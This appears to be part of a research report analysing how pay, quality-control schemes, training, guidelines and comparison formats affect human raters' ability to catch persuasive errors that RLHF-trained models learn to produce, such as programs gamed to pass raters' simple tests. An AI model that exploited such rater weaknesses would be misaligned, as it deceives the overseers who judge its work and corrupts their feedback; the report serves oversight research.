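Mason and Watts (2009), in *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, had workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk put traffic pictures in chronological order and search for words in puzzles. Higher pay led workers to do more work but not better work. Workers who earned more also thought their work was worth more, so they felt no better rewarded than those who earned less. The payment scheme mattered more than the amount. Paying for each finished puzzle produced better work at lower cost than paying for each word found.

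In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for quality. The bonuses improved work on some tasks, such as finding spelling mistakes, if they were large enough for workers to notice. On other tasks they had no effect. The researchers conclude that a bonus helps only if more effort produces better work.

These were small online tasks, and none used text that a model had learned to make convincing. Still, their results suggest that raising pay from \$15 to \$60 an hour would not by itself make raters much harder to fool. A correctness bonus could help a programmer who has time to run another test. It could help the reading raters less, because they had already used their three minutes, and it could do almost nothing for a generalist judging astrophysics. The study's pay therefore probably causes only a small understatement for the reading task.

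### Hours, items and the work that nobody measures

Hourly pay rewards neither rushing nor care, so the developer has to rely on conscience, supervision or the rater's wish to keep the job to get careful work. Under a piece rate, or pay per completed item, raters who take longer to check their work earn less per hour. At \$1 an item, a rater who spends three minutes on each earns \$20 an hour, and one who spends five minutes earns \$12.

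A piece rate can also influence which items people judge. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily choose their tasks from a dashboard, according to Cox. If they earned a fixed amount per task, they would have a reason to skip long conversations. But International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* mentions reported pay of over \$50 an hour for some of OpenAI's work, and people paid by the hour have less reason to avoid long tasks.

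Some arrangements combine hourly pay and piece rates. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, describes pay cuts for running over time. An hourly wage with a limit on paid minutes per item is close to a piece rate, because checking beyond that limit is unpaid. Competition for tasks can have a similar effect. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project where the workforce tripled while the client was cutting the time per task, and workers had to compete for the available tasks.

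The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom explain in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) why paying for what can be measured may make the rest of the work worse. In their theory, a worker divides effort among several goals, and the employer can measure only some of them. If effort on one goal leaves less for the others, a stronger reward for the measured goal draws effort away from the unmeasured ones. The employer may do better with a flat wage, as long as people will do some of the unmeasured work without being rewarded for it.

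A developer can easily measure raters' speed and their agreement with colleagues, but it is hard to measure whether a rater finds errors that everyone else missed, because the developer would have to know about those errors. By Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning, paying raters more for speed should make them miss subtle errors more often, even if everything the developer measures improves.

### Gold items and reviewers

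A developer can recover some of the laboratory's advantage by mixing gold items, which have known answers, into ordinary work. In the main study, every item was in effect a gold item. One Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that his employer rates workers weekly using quality-control tasks, which may be gold items.

Suppose a vendor hides ten gold items among 200 and requires at least eight right answers on them. A rater who clicks at random between two options has about a 5% chance of passing, while a rater who usually gets 90% of such items right has a 93% chance. Ten items are enough to remove most raters who aren't reading.

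Gold items are much less useful for checking whether raters catch persuasive errors, because someone must already have found the flaw in an answer before it can become a gold item. If a new version of the policy invents more plausible sources than the old one, the gold set will not include examples until someone notices. A conscientious rater who always believes invented sources can pass as easily as one who looks them up. Worse, a vendor that takes its gold labels from ordinary raters may record a persuasive wrong answer as right, and then mark down anyone who spots the error.

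Vendors also have senior raters review other people's work. Unlike a vote count, a review can let a rater explain an error they found so that the reviewer can check it. But a former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without expertise in business had marked down their work, although business was the worker's own subject. The worker could appeal, but because appeals took too much labour, managers often suggested doing more good work to raise the average instead. If that is common, a rater who finds a subtle error will often have nobody to explain it to.

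Raters may not know how vendors judge them. Half of the respondents called the criteria for staying in good standing somewhat unclear, and another 36% called them very unclear.

### A bonus for agreeing

Agreement-based quality control evaluates raters by how often their labels match those of other raters or reviewers. It doesn't require known correct answers, so a vendor can apply it to every item.

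Suppose 70% of raters approve the claim that Los Angeles is further west than Reno, but one rater checks a map and finds that the claim is false. The vendor pays a \$1 bonus if a rater's verdict matches that of another rater chosen at random. This rater would earn an average of 30 cents for rejecting the claim and 70 cents for approving it, so an honest verdict costs the rater 40 cents on average.

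More generally, if a share $a$ of the other raters approve a wrong answer and the bonus is $B$, the expected gain from rejecting it instead of approving it is

$$B(1-a) - Ba = B(1-2a)$$

When raters are paid for agreeing with each other, a rater who honestly rejects an error gains if the error is obvious, because most people reject it, but loses if more than half are fooled. The loss is larger when the rater is compared with a majority instead of one other rater. If five other raters each approve with 70% probability, the majority approves 84% of the time, and with a $1 bonus for agreement, honesty costs the rater 67 cents on average.

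The false positive rates in the main study can stand in for $a$. No such bonus existed in the study, but with a \$1 bonus, a rater who had found the flaw in a wrong answer would have gained or lost the following by rejecting it:

| Task and training reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | +18 cents | −30 cents |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +7 cents | −40 cents |
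| Programs, two simplest tests | +41 cents | +4 cents |

On the reading task, training would have turned a reward for honesty into a penalty, even if the vendor's rules stayed the same. The other raters in this calculation also had a reason to be right. If they too had earned more by agreeing, they might have approved more wrong answers, which would have made the penalty larger.

An agreement bonus can do harm even when no rater lies. Suppose raters earn \$1 each time their verdict on an answer matches another rater's. Of 100 answers, 80 are right and 20 are wrong but persuasive, and other raters approve 90% of the right ones and 70% of the wrong ones. A rater who approves everything without reading will earn \$86, while one who checks everything and never makes a mistake will earn \$78 and take much longer. If the \$1 bonus were for correctness instead, the first rater would earn \$80 and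 the second \$100.

However, a rater who spots an error may well assume that others will spot it too, in which case honest reporting looks like the profitable choice. The bonus discourages reporting only if raters expect to be in the minority or have learned from lost bonuses that unusual verdicts are risky. Many may never learn which verdicts cost them money, because workers find their evaluation metrics unclear.

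### What agreement checks are good for

Agreement checks are a cheap way to remove bad labels. Suppose attentive raters are each right on 85% of ordinary comparisons and make their mistakes independently. Two of them will agree 74.5% of the time ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$). A rater who clicks at random will agree with an attentive rater 50% of the time, and one who judges just as accurately but deliberately picks the answer they think is worse will agree about 25% of the time. After a hundred items, a vendor can tell the three apart quite reliably.

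A lenient cut-off for agreement need not penalize raters who find hidden flaws. If 10% of the items contain persuasive errors like the Reno answer, a rater who catches all of them will agree with other raters about 70% of the time, compared with 73% for a typical attentive rater. A vendor that dismisses raters below 60% will usually keep both.

The danger comes from per-item bonuses and very strict targets. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that workers had to reach 97% accuracy using written guidance that did not cover the range of answers they saw. The survey does not record how the company measured accuracy. If the company compared raters' verdicts with those of reviewers as easy to fool as the raters in the example, and a hundred items contained ten persuasive errors, a rater who caught all ten would disagree with the reviewers seven times, while the target allows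 three disagreements.

In the main study, Wen and colleagues dropped applicants who blindly agreed with the model's arguments. A project that strictly screens raters by how often they agree with their colleagues could keep such people if most of those colleagues were also fooled. The study therefore probably understates how many persuasive errors raters approve in production projects with strict agreement targets. Nobody has tested what happens when a policy trains on labels from raters with an agreement bonus. The Chatbot Arena voters whose votes were used to train one of the study's reward models had no such incentive.

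### Rewarding honesty without the answers

Economists have looked for payments that reward honest reports even when nobody knows the truth. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser set out the best-known approach, which they called peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). The scheme turns a rater's report into a forecast of what a colleague will say, and pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast is rather than for matching the colleague.

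Suppose that when one rater finds a flaw in an answer, a second rater rejects that answer 30% of the time. When the first finds none, the second rejects it 10% of the time. The scheme therefore converts "reject" into a forecast of 30% and "approve" into a forecast of 10%. It then pays \$1 minus the squared error of the forecast, counting the colleague's verdict as 1 for a rejection and 0 for an approval. For a rater who has found a flaw, the expected payments in dollars are

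$$\text{reject: } 1 - (0.3 \times 0.7^2 + 0.7 \times 0.3^2) = 0.79$$

$$\text{approve: } 1 - (0.3 \times 0.9^2 + 0.7 \times 0.1^2) = 0.75$$

A rater now earns 4 cents more by reporting honestly, even though 70% of colleagues will disagree. The scheme works because colleagues are still more likely than usual to reject a response when the rater has found a flaw in it.

Four cents is not much for several minutes of checking. The vendor would also have to know the two rates in advance. The scheme relies on the other raters being honest, because if everyone approves everything, no rater gains by being the first to stop.

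Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) raise a more serious problem with peer prediction, which pays raters for how well their ratings predict other raters', in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. Raters may find it easier to predict one another from a superficial feature they all notice than by checking carefully. A confident tone is one such feature, and a language model in training also learns to produce it. Gao and colleagues argue that occasional checks by a trusted expert can work better without peer prediction than with it. This seems right for persuasive errors, since only someone who knows of an error can reward a rater for finding it. No AI developer appears to have said publicly that it pays raters by peer prediction.

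### Withheld pay and suspensions

Losing an account matters more to a rater than losing 40 cents. In the US survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those were not paid during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost three months of work over an alleged violation of community guidelines and regained access after a manager they had worked with intervened. The worker concluded that an automated system had flagged the account for no good reason.

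According to Cook, Outlier's terms let the company hold payments while it investigates a task and withhold "some or all amounts accrued" if it decides that a worker broke the rules. Infobae adds that the company can close an account immediately, without notice and for any reason, and that Posada found the same wording in the 2021 terms of Remotasks, an older Scale AI platform. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) summarises Posada's view that gig-style conditions are spreading even to doctors and lawyers.

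Scale AI and other defendants agreed to pay \$12.5 million to settle an American lawsuit over unpaid wages and expenses, but they deny breaking the law, Infobae reports. Another American lawsuit alleges that Mercor deducted hours before paying its contractors. The allegation remains unproven, and Mercor has asked for individual arbitration.

Even a small risk of suspension can outweigh an agreement bonus. At the survey's medians, three months without work costs a rater about \$5,700. If each disagreement with a colleague raised the chance of a suspension by one in a thousand (an invented figure), each one would cost the rater \$5.70 on average. Rejecting the Reno answer makes a disagreement 40 percentage points more likely, so rejecting it would cost about \$2.30 on average, nearly six times the loss from the bonus. Raters in the main study faced no comparable risk once they had passed the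 screening.

Withheld pay can also bias raters towards finding fault. The former Outlier worker described two-hour tasks that paid nothing unless the worker got the AI to fail, and circe's friend needed questions that were hard for the model. Such requirements give raters a reason to call a correct answer wrong. On these projects, raters may approve fewer errors than in the laboratory but also reject more good answers, unless a reviewer catches the false claim. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve all the mathematics questions and their answers.

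### Random clicks and borrowed opinions

Some raters have AI do the work for them. Mercor's spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal*, in the story that Mint carried, that the company had caught some contractors using AI to critique AI. Months later, one contractor on OpenAI work admitted to Cox that they had done the same and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which questioned the "authenticity" of their work. The contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and had felt no joy in the job. These accounts indicate that the practice occurs, but nobody outside the companies knows how common it is.

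The guidance for OpenAI's reviewers is not to tell raters why they are suspected of using AI, since an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. This keeps the warning signs useful, but an honest rater who works fast and often uses dashes may never learn why they were suspected.

A different contractor, who admitted to choosing at random or picking the worst answer, doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people rate the same kind of material. For random choices, the arithmetic largely supports this. Suppose 75% of attentive raters prefer the better of two answers, and a fifth of all labels are random. The recorded share falls to

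$$0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 70\%$$

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, random choices shrink the better answer's lead from about 1.10 points to 0.85. The developer then needs about 75% more labels to estimate the attentive raters' preference as precisely as before. A rater who always chooses the answer they think is worse does twice as much harm as one who chooses at random, so a tenth of raters doing this would lower the recorded share to 70%, just as a fifth choosing at random would. Random noise mainly makes the signal weaker and more expensive to collect, and it doesn't teach the policy any particular mistake.

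Shared errors differ from random ones because collecting more labels reinforces them. If 70% of attentive raters prefer the wrong answer about Reno, the reward model will learn to score it 0.85 points above the right one. If random labels made up a fifth of the total, that lead would fall to 0.66 points. A vendor that removed the random labels would improve its data in general, but it would also restore the wrong answer's full lead.

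Raters who consult a chatbot are more likely to share mistakes, because many people who put the same question to the same chatbot will get the same verdict, even when it is wrong. Suppose 30% of raters copy one chatbot that always gives the same verdict on an item. Suppose also that the chatbot is as accurate as an attentive person and that its mistakes are independent of other raters' mistakes. Each copier will agree with a randomly chosen colleague about 82% of the time, compared with 74.5% for someone who does the work honestly. A vendor that looked only at agreement would rank the copiers first, so reviewers have good reason to look at wording and speed as well.

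Wen and colleagues took precautions against chatbot use on the programming task, so those results reflect unaided human judgement more closely than some commercial data does. This difference could bias the comparison either way. A good chatbot might catch errors that a tired contractor would miss, in which case the study would overstate the problem. But a rater who asks ChatGPT to judge ChatGPT's answers is consulting a model that may miss the same errors as the one in training, and an independent judge is most needed for those errors.

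## What instructions and training do raters receive?

Raters on the main study's reading task practised on ten arguments and then judged only whether an argument was correct. A contractor who compares answers for a developer may instead have to follow a long document of rules that lists correctness as one of several qualities. Raters are still novices after ten practice items, so the study may overstate how easily a model fools an experienced contractor. But judging only correctness keeps raters focused on errors, so the study may understate how many errors contractors miss when they have to judge other qualities too.

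Developers published their fullest accounts of choosing and instructing raters between 2020 and 2024, and practice may have changed since.

### Choosing and training raters

In an early OpenAI project on summarising text, raters liked summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to bring raters' judgements closer to the researchers' through training. The researchers first compared many summaries of Reddit posts themselves, discussed disagreements with a few raters, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. New recruits did paid practice in which, for some items, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. While working, raters could ask questions in a chat room or at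 office hours.

Raters also had to write down what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who already knew the story might miss.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes four screening tests. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared both with its researchers' judgments. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts and said which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech about. The soft pass marks were 75% agreement for flags and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written responses. Candidates could get credit for catching a false claim only in the ranking test, and only if the researchers had caught it too.

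Anthropic took almost the opposite approach and did not filter raters by the quality of their labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge it well, so they spot-checked raters' writing. About 20 workers had produced some 80% of the data, so Anthropic concentrated its checks on them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) interprets the contrast with OpenAI as a difference of principle, in which OpenAI used raters to extend its researchers' own judgement, whereas Anthropic treated raters' choices as evidence about what is helpful.

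For Llama 2, Meta tested applicants' understanding of its guidelines, their reading and writing, and their handling of sensitive topics. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, links these tests to the people who wrote example answers for the model to imitate, but could not establish whether the preference raters took them too.

| Project | Who agreed with whom | Agreement |
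|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Raters with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Raters with researchers | about 63% |

Anthropic's lower agreement rate fits its lighter training, but it rests on about 320 comparisons that the researchers suspected were unrepresentative. In the InstructGPT data, the unscreened group agreed more often than the screened group, which is a reason not to expect much from screening, although the unscreened group may have had easier items. For Llama 2, Meta reports only that raters agreed more when two responses clearly differed. These rates don't measure how many false claims the raters caught.

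Discussion seems to help raters agree more than any test does. When two OpenAI researchers discussed a comparison of summaries, they agreed afterward about 95% of the time.

### Truth against helpfulness

OpenAI gave its summary raters six qualities to consider, roughly in order of importance: essence (how well the summary represents the post), clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Accuracy came third, but a summary full of false claims would presumably also do badly on essence.

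For InstructGPT, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness over truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models, "since this is what we really care about". A laboratory study in which raters judge only correctness therefore resembles OpenAI's final evaluations more than the labeling used to train the model. The long excerpt in the InstructGPT paper comes from the evaluation instructions, so anyone who mistakes it for the training instructions will get the priorities backwards.

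Putting helpfulness first did not make InstructGPT less truthful than its predecessor, GPT-3. On tasks that supplied a source text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures include only the fabrications that raters noticed, and fabrications are easier to notice when there is a source text to check.

Anthropic asked raters to choose the more "helpful and honest" response and told them that lying isn't helpful, but otherwise let them decide what the words meant. It did not expect them to do much fact-checking. Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although broken links are among the easiest falsehoods to detect. The researchers did not focus on honesty, because they thought methods other than human feedback might improve it more efficiently.

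According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta wrote separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and collected more than 1.4 million comparisons. It defined helpfulness as how well a response fulfils a request and provides the information the user wanted, and had no separate category for truth. Meta left out any comparison in which a rater had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, but the paper describes no similar rule for false responses.

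In the later process described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta encouraged raters to edit the response they preferred, so a rater who found a false claim could remove it. But Meta trained only on comparisons in which the rater had called the chosen response "better" or "significantly better". A rater who finds one wrong number in an otherwise good response might mark the other response only "slightly better", and Meta would then discard the comparison.

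### One wrong answer under two rules

Anthropic researchers wrote a test item in which a user asks how American presidential elections work. In one answer, the assistant apologises for not knowing and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched a government website and explains the Electoral College fluently, but says there are 270 electors and a candidate needs 250 to win. The correct numbers are 538 and 270.

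Suppose a rater gives each answer a score from 1 to 5. The scores here are invented.

| Rule | What the rater does | Apology | Wrong explanation | Recorded choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify the facts | Looks up the number of electors | 2 | 1 | Apology |
| Judge from current knowledge | Remembers hearing "270" on election nights | 2 | 5 | Wrong explanation |

A little knowledge makes the second rater's mistake more likely, because 270 is a familiar number.

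Popular Science reported that Google's 2023 guidelines for Bard let raters rely on either their current knowledge or a quick web search. A quick search would have shown that the number was wrong, but a rater relying on memory might have missed the error. Two raters could therefore have followed the same guidelines and recorded opposite labels.

If 80% of raters verify the facts and choose the apology, the Bradley-Terry formula scores the apology about 1.4 points above the wrong explanation. If 75% of raters working from memory choose the explanation, it scores about 1.1 points above the apology. The instruction to verify facts therefore changes the gap between the same two answers by about 2.5 points.

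Verification may not determine the label either, because a rater who finds the false numbers still has to decide how much they matter. OpenAI's evaluation instructions allowed raters to prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. The explanation is clearly more helpful than an apology, but raters could disagree about whether two wrong numbers make it only "slightly" less truthful. The training instructions put helpfulness first, so raters following them would be more likely to prefer the explanation. That label would still reward the policy for a false claim, though it would not be rater exploitation in the strict sense, since the rater noticed the error and followed the rules.

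Anthropic's reward models scored the wrong explanation much higher. Bai and colleagues think this may be because people wrote that explanation, while the models were trained only on machine-written text.

### Guidelines and rubrics since 2025

Under the guidelines that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer3-Preference, raters score each response on five qualities, explain the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and then justify their final preference in another 10 to 50 words. They may use a search engine to check facts, but not a language model. Writing these reasons takes more effort than clicking on a preference, and reviewers can check them.

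The same guidelines tell raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice and questions that need information from after July 2024. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to how raters handle such requests, where errors can be serious or hard to check.

Human raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a family of reward models, received a guideline that included passages about using language models. The developers removed those passages before giving the guideline to AI judges, which also received notes on what to look for in each comparison. The Polish project behind *PLLuM* (2025) required every rater to complete a calibration phase with individual reports and group debriefings, much as OpenAI had done in 2020. It reserved controversial and toxic prompts for staff with extra training.

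In 2026, reviewers on OpenAI's Project Lily reportedly flagged only obvious mistakes. Their rule about facts was looser than the one for NVIDIA's raters and much looser than the one for raters in the main study.

Some developers now also pay specialists to write the scoring criteria, or rubric, for a particular question. The Mercor contractor who described tasks lasting several hours was doing this kind of work. Suppose a political scientist writes the following rubric for the election question:

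- 3 points for giving the number of electors as 538
- 3 points for giving the number needed to win as 270
- 2 points for explaining that most states award all their electors to the winner
- 2 points for an explanation that a beginner could follow

Someone who knows nothing about American politics can now catch both wrong numbers, and the wrong explanation earns only 4 points out of 10. But the apology earns 0, so the wrong explanation still scores higher. If the rubric also deducted 3 points for each wrong number, the explanation would score −2, below the apology.

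The rubric would still not cover a third mistake. The explanation gives each state as many electors as it has members of the House of Representatives, leaving out the two for its senators. Training a policy on many such rubrics would strongly reward getting the listed facts right and reward accuracy about everything else much less.

### Workers' accounts of their training

In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87% of respondents said they were regularly assigned tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This happened several times a day to 20%, several times a week to 26%, and at least once a month to 37%. Those shares total only 83%, so the 87% probably includes everyone who didn't answer "never" (13%). The 46% who were assigned such tasks at least several times a week are better evidence of a serious problem, at least among these self-selected respondents.

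Only 15% of respondents called their training highly effective, and 36% called it not effective. 14% found the metrics for staying in good standing completely clear. Raters who don't know how the vendor measures quality can't tell whether spending ten minutes checking a claim will help or hurt their standing.

Some of the training may not happen. A WeLocalize rater said employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it so that they don't have to pay for it. Training time was unpaid for 26% of all respondents and 56% of independent contractors. A Telus worker said the training covered ordinary tasks but not complicated ones.

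An AI fact checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions to the instructions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work. OpenAI also revised its InstructGPT instructions during the project, as the researchers learned what they wanted to measure. Raters may find such changes confusing even when they reflect what the developer has learned.

Raters probably also have less contact with researchers than they did in the early projects. Researchers can answer questions from 40 people in a chat room, but hardly from the more than ten thousand contractors on one of OpenAI's recent projects. If many commercial raters are as poorly prepared as the survey suggests, the main study's raters were at little disadvantage with ten practice items.

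### Known faults and predictable criteria

Training can greatly change how people apply a rule. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes 70 full-time crowdworkers, experienced in commercial data labelling, who marked answers as harmful or harmless. At first, they and the researchers disagreed about basic matters, including whether an answer's correctness should count towards its harmlessness. More detailed criteria raised agreement by about 15%. Over two months of inspections, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%.

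Written guidelines also reduced disagreement among annotators in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2's safety training. Annotators disagreed about roughly 8% of one model's outputs before the guidelines existed and 3% afterwards, though practice may explain part of the change. Guidelines cannot cover everything a rater needs to notice. One output joked that a man called Tanaka was too busy working as a ninja to travel. An annotator with an East Asian background flagged it as harmful, but a North African annotator did not.

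Asking separate questions can help too. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 69% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 67% about which was safer, but only 62% when they gave one overall preference. A policy trained on the overall preferences became more helpful but gained much less in safety than one trained on the separate judgements. The training method also differed, so the separate questions may not account for all of the improvement.

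A separate question about facts directs raters' attention to errors, but raters still need the means to find them. Hosking and colleagues' workers had such a question and permission to search, but little time. They marked far fewer factual errors than the researchers did.

The main study gives the clearest evidence that fixed criteria can backfire. Its programming models were rewarded for passing two known tests, and their incorrect programs became good at passing the few simple tests that raters wrote. A computer applied that criterion, whereas a person using a rubric can notice things it leaves out. Still, a model trained on human ratings learns from whatever the raters consistently reward.

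Stiennon and colleagues saw a milder version with human judgements. Their criteria put essence first and conciseness fifth. After training, the models improved most at covering a post's important information, and they wrote longer summaries. Length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over a version that had only imitated human summaries, so most of the improvement was probably real, but training had also raised ratings by making summaries longer.

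Wang and colleagues told their code raters to check for sufficient comments and an established coding style. Such an instruction might have discouraged the tangled code that models learned to write in the main study. But it would also lead raters to credit a wrong program for tidy comments, even if those comments described what the program was supposed to do instead of what it did.

Rater instructions leave out some faults. Lambert points out that developers often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give vendors. A rater can then follow every instruction and still prefer the answer that flatters the user.

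Training raters to spot one kind of error helps less if the model trained on their ratings shifts to other kinds. Suppose that, of 100 wrong answers, 60 contain invented quotations and 40 contain misread statistics, and that untrained raters catch 40% of each. After training on invented quotations, raters catch 90% of those but still only 40% of the misread statistics, so they find 70 errors instead of 40. The model now gains much less from inventing quotations. If it shifts until 10 wrong answers contain invented quotations and 90 contain misread statistics, the trained raters will find 45 errors.

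A developer that updates its guidelines between training rounds can respond to such a shift if someone notices it. No published experiment appears to have trained policies on labels collected under different instructions and then compared how many wrong answers raters accepted. On the available evidence, a study with lightly trained raters probably overstates how many familiar faults a well-run commercial team would miss. Its estimate may be much more accurate for faults that guidelines don't yet cover.

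## Do laboratory screens and tasks resemble production work?

Raters in the main study judged one answer at a time and could check it against the passage or by running the program.

Commercial raters more often see two or more complete replies to a prompt and say which they prefer, usually without a document that shows which choice is right. Lambert writes that no one has carefully studied how small changes to such screens affect people's choices.

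### One answer or two

A second reply can help a rater find an error. If two replies differ on whether Reno or Los Angeles is further west, at least one must be wrong, and the rater knows what to look up. A rater who saw only the Los Angeles reply would not get this hint.

A rater can pick a winner by tone or layout without deciding whether either reply is true. Lambert mentions "prefix bias", in which the opening of a reply influences the choice too much. An error in the fourth paragraph may then not affect the choice.

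The same weakness in raters also produces different numbers in the two formats. Imagine raters who approve a share $r$ of right answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones when they judge them singly. Given one of each, they choose the answer they approve of, and toss a coin if they approve both or neither. They choose the wrong answer with probability

$$f(1-r) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[fr + (1-f)(1-r)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(f - r)$$

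If raters approve 80% of right answers, and training raises their false positive rate from 50% to 70%, their wrong choices rise from 35% to 45% of comparisons. That increase is half as large as the increase in false positives, so for pairs with one right answer, the main study's figures may overstate how many extra comparisons raters would get wrong. Raters who notice contradictions should do better than the formula predicts, and raters who go by tone may do worse.

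### When both answers are wrong

Often neither answer is right, especially on hard questions. The table assumes that a policy writes two answers independently.

| Chance that each answer is right | Both right | One right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

A model often repeats its mistakes, so two answers from the same model are probably both wrong more often than this.

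A rater who judges two wrong answers separately and spots both errors can reject both. In a comparison, the same rater has to pick one unless the screen offers another option, and an eight-point scale has no midpoint for a tie. The choice can still be useful for training the policy if one answer is less wrong than the other. If they are equally wrong, the rater can only choose by presentation. Comparisons on hard questions can therefore reward persuasive writing even when raters are good at spotting errors.

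Some screens let raters decline to pick a winner. Chatbot Arena has included a tie button. NVIDIA's raters could mark "Neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues removed any comparison that received even one such vote. A single rater who recognised that both answers were false could keep the pair out of the training data, but a rater who found only one false answer could be outvoted. However, removing the pair means the reward model gets no training signal that both answers were bad.

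The main study allows a loose check on whether the format of the training judgements matters. It used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on verdicts on single arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena comparisons, and the false positive rate rose by about 24 points with each. The similarity could be a coincidence, because the people, the questions and the time taken also differed, and neither reward model was given the story.

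### The same items in two formats

To isolate the effect of format, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) gave people the same items twice in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper. The participants were 33 members of a graduate computer science course, and the items were 720 conversations from Anthropic's public data, each ending in two alternative replies. Participants scored each reply from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the two replies directly. Two people judged every item in both formats.

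| Verdicts compared | Same | Opposite | One tie, one preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, both using single scores | 54% | 14% | 32% |
| Two people, both comparing directly | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| One person, single scores against direct comparison | 60% | 12% | 28% |

People agreed with one another about equally well when comparing items as when scoring them, although developers often assume that comparisons are more reliable. When the format changed, people contradicted themselves nearly as often as two people contradicted each other. The items that caused serious disagreement overlapped by only about 25% between the formats.

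Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that scores and comparisons may measure different things. That may be right, but nobody repeated the task in the same format, so we don't know how often people would have contradicted themselves without a change of format. With only two people per item, chance could also explain some of the change in which items looked ambiguous.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) reports that scores and comparisons disagree about 60% of the time. Its human data cover 500 pairs of replies from a small model. People scored each reply from 1 to 7 and also compared the two replies in each pair directly. Most of the disagreement involves ties. In 45% of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, while the two formats picked opposite winners in only 14%, close to Dsouza and Kovatchev's 12%.

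It is unclear whether comparing replies or scoring them makes people more attentive to errors. Bansal and colleagues write that people favour accuracy when comparing replies and denser text when scoring them. In an example they discuss, however, people comparing replies chose the denser one, and people scoring them marked it down for its density. Neither experiment used questions with known answers, so neither can show which format leads people to miss fewer false claims.

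Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the format matters when people evaluate a finished system. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 replies to a prompt. People then judged the selected replies against those of a reference model.

| How people evaluated the replies | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on scores | Gain in win rate, reward model trained on comparisons |
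|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Single scores | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

In each evaluation format, the system trained with that format gained more than the other, though only slightly more when people gave single scores. If people judged all 553 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about four points, so the evidence is only suggestive. Still, it raises a concern about the version of the main study that used Chatbot Arena votes, where the reward model learned from comparisons but raters judged answers one at a time. That test may have missed some of what the policy learned about winning comparisons.

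### How a scale can reverse a preference

Researchers often average raters' scores to decide which of two systems is better. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) use utility theory from economics to examine the assumptions this method makes about raters. They find that raters often violate these assumptions, and they prove that Likert scales, which offer a fixed set of ordered scores, can reverse the true preference in some cases.

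In one hypothetical case, two models answer the same four questions about medicines, and a rater scores each answer from 1 to 5.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Model Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |

Model X has the higher average, but its last answer recommends a dangerous dose. The rater cannot score that answer below 1. If the rater thinks it deserves −20, Model X's average should be −1.25, and the rater would much rather use Model Y. Binary comparisons don't solve the problem, because Model X still wins three of the four comparisons.

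Instead of averaging scores, the main study counts only whether a rater approved each answer. This is reasonable for measuring how often errors get past raters, but it doesn't show whether those errors are trivial or dangerous.

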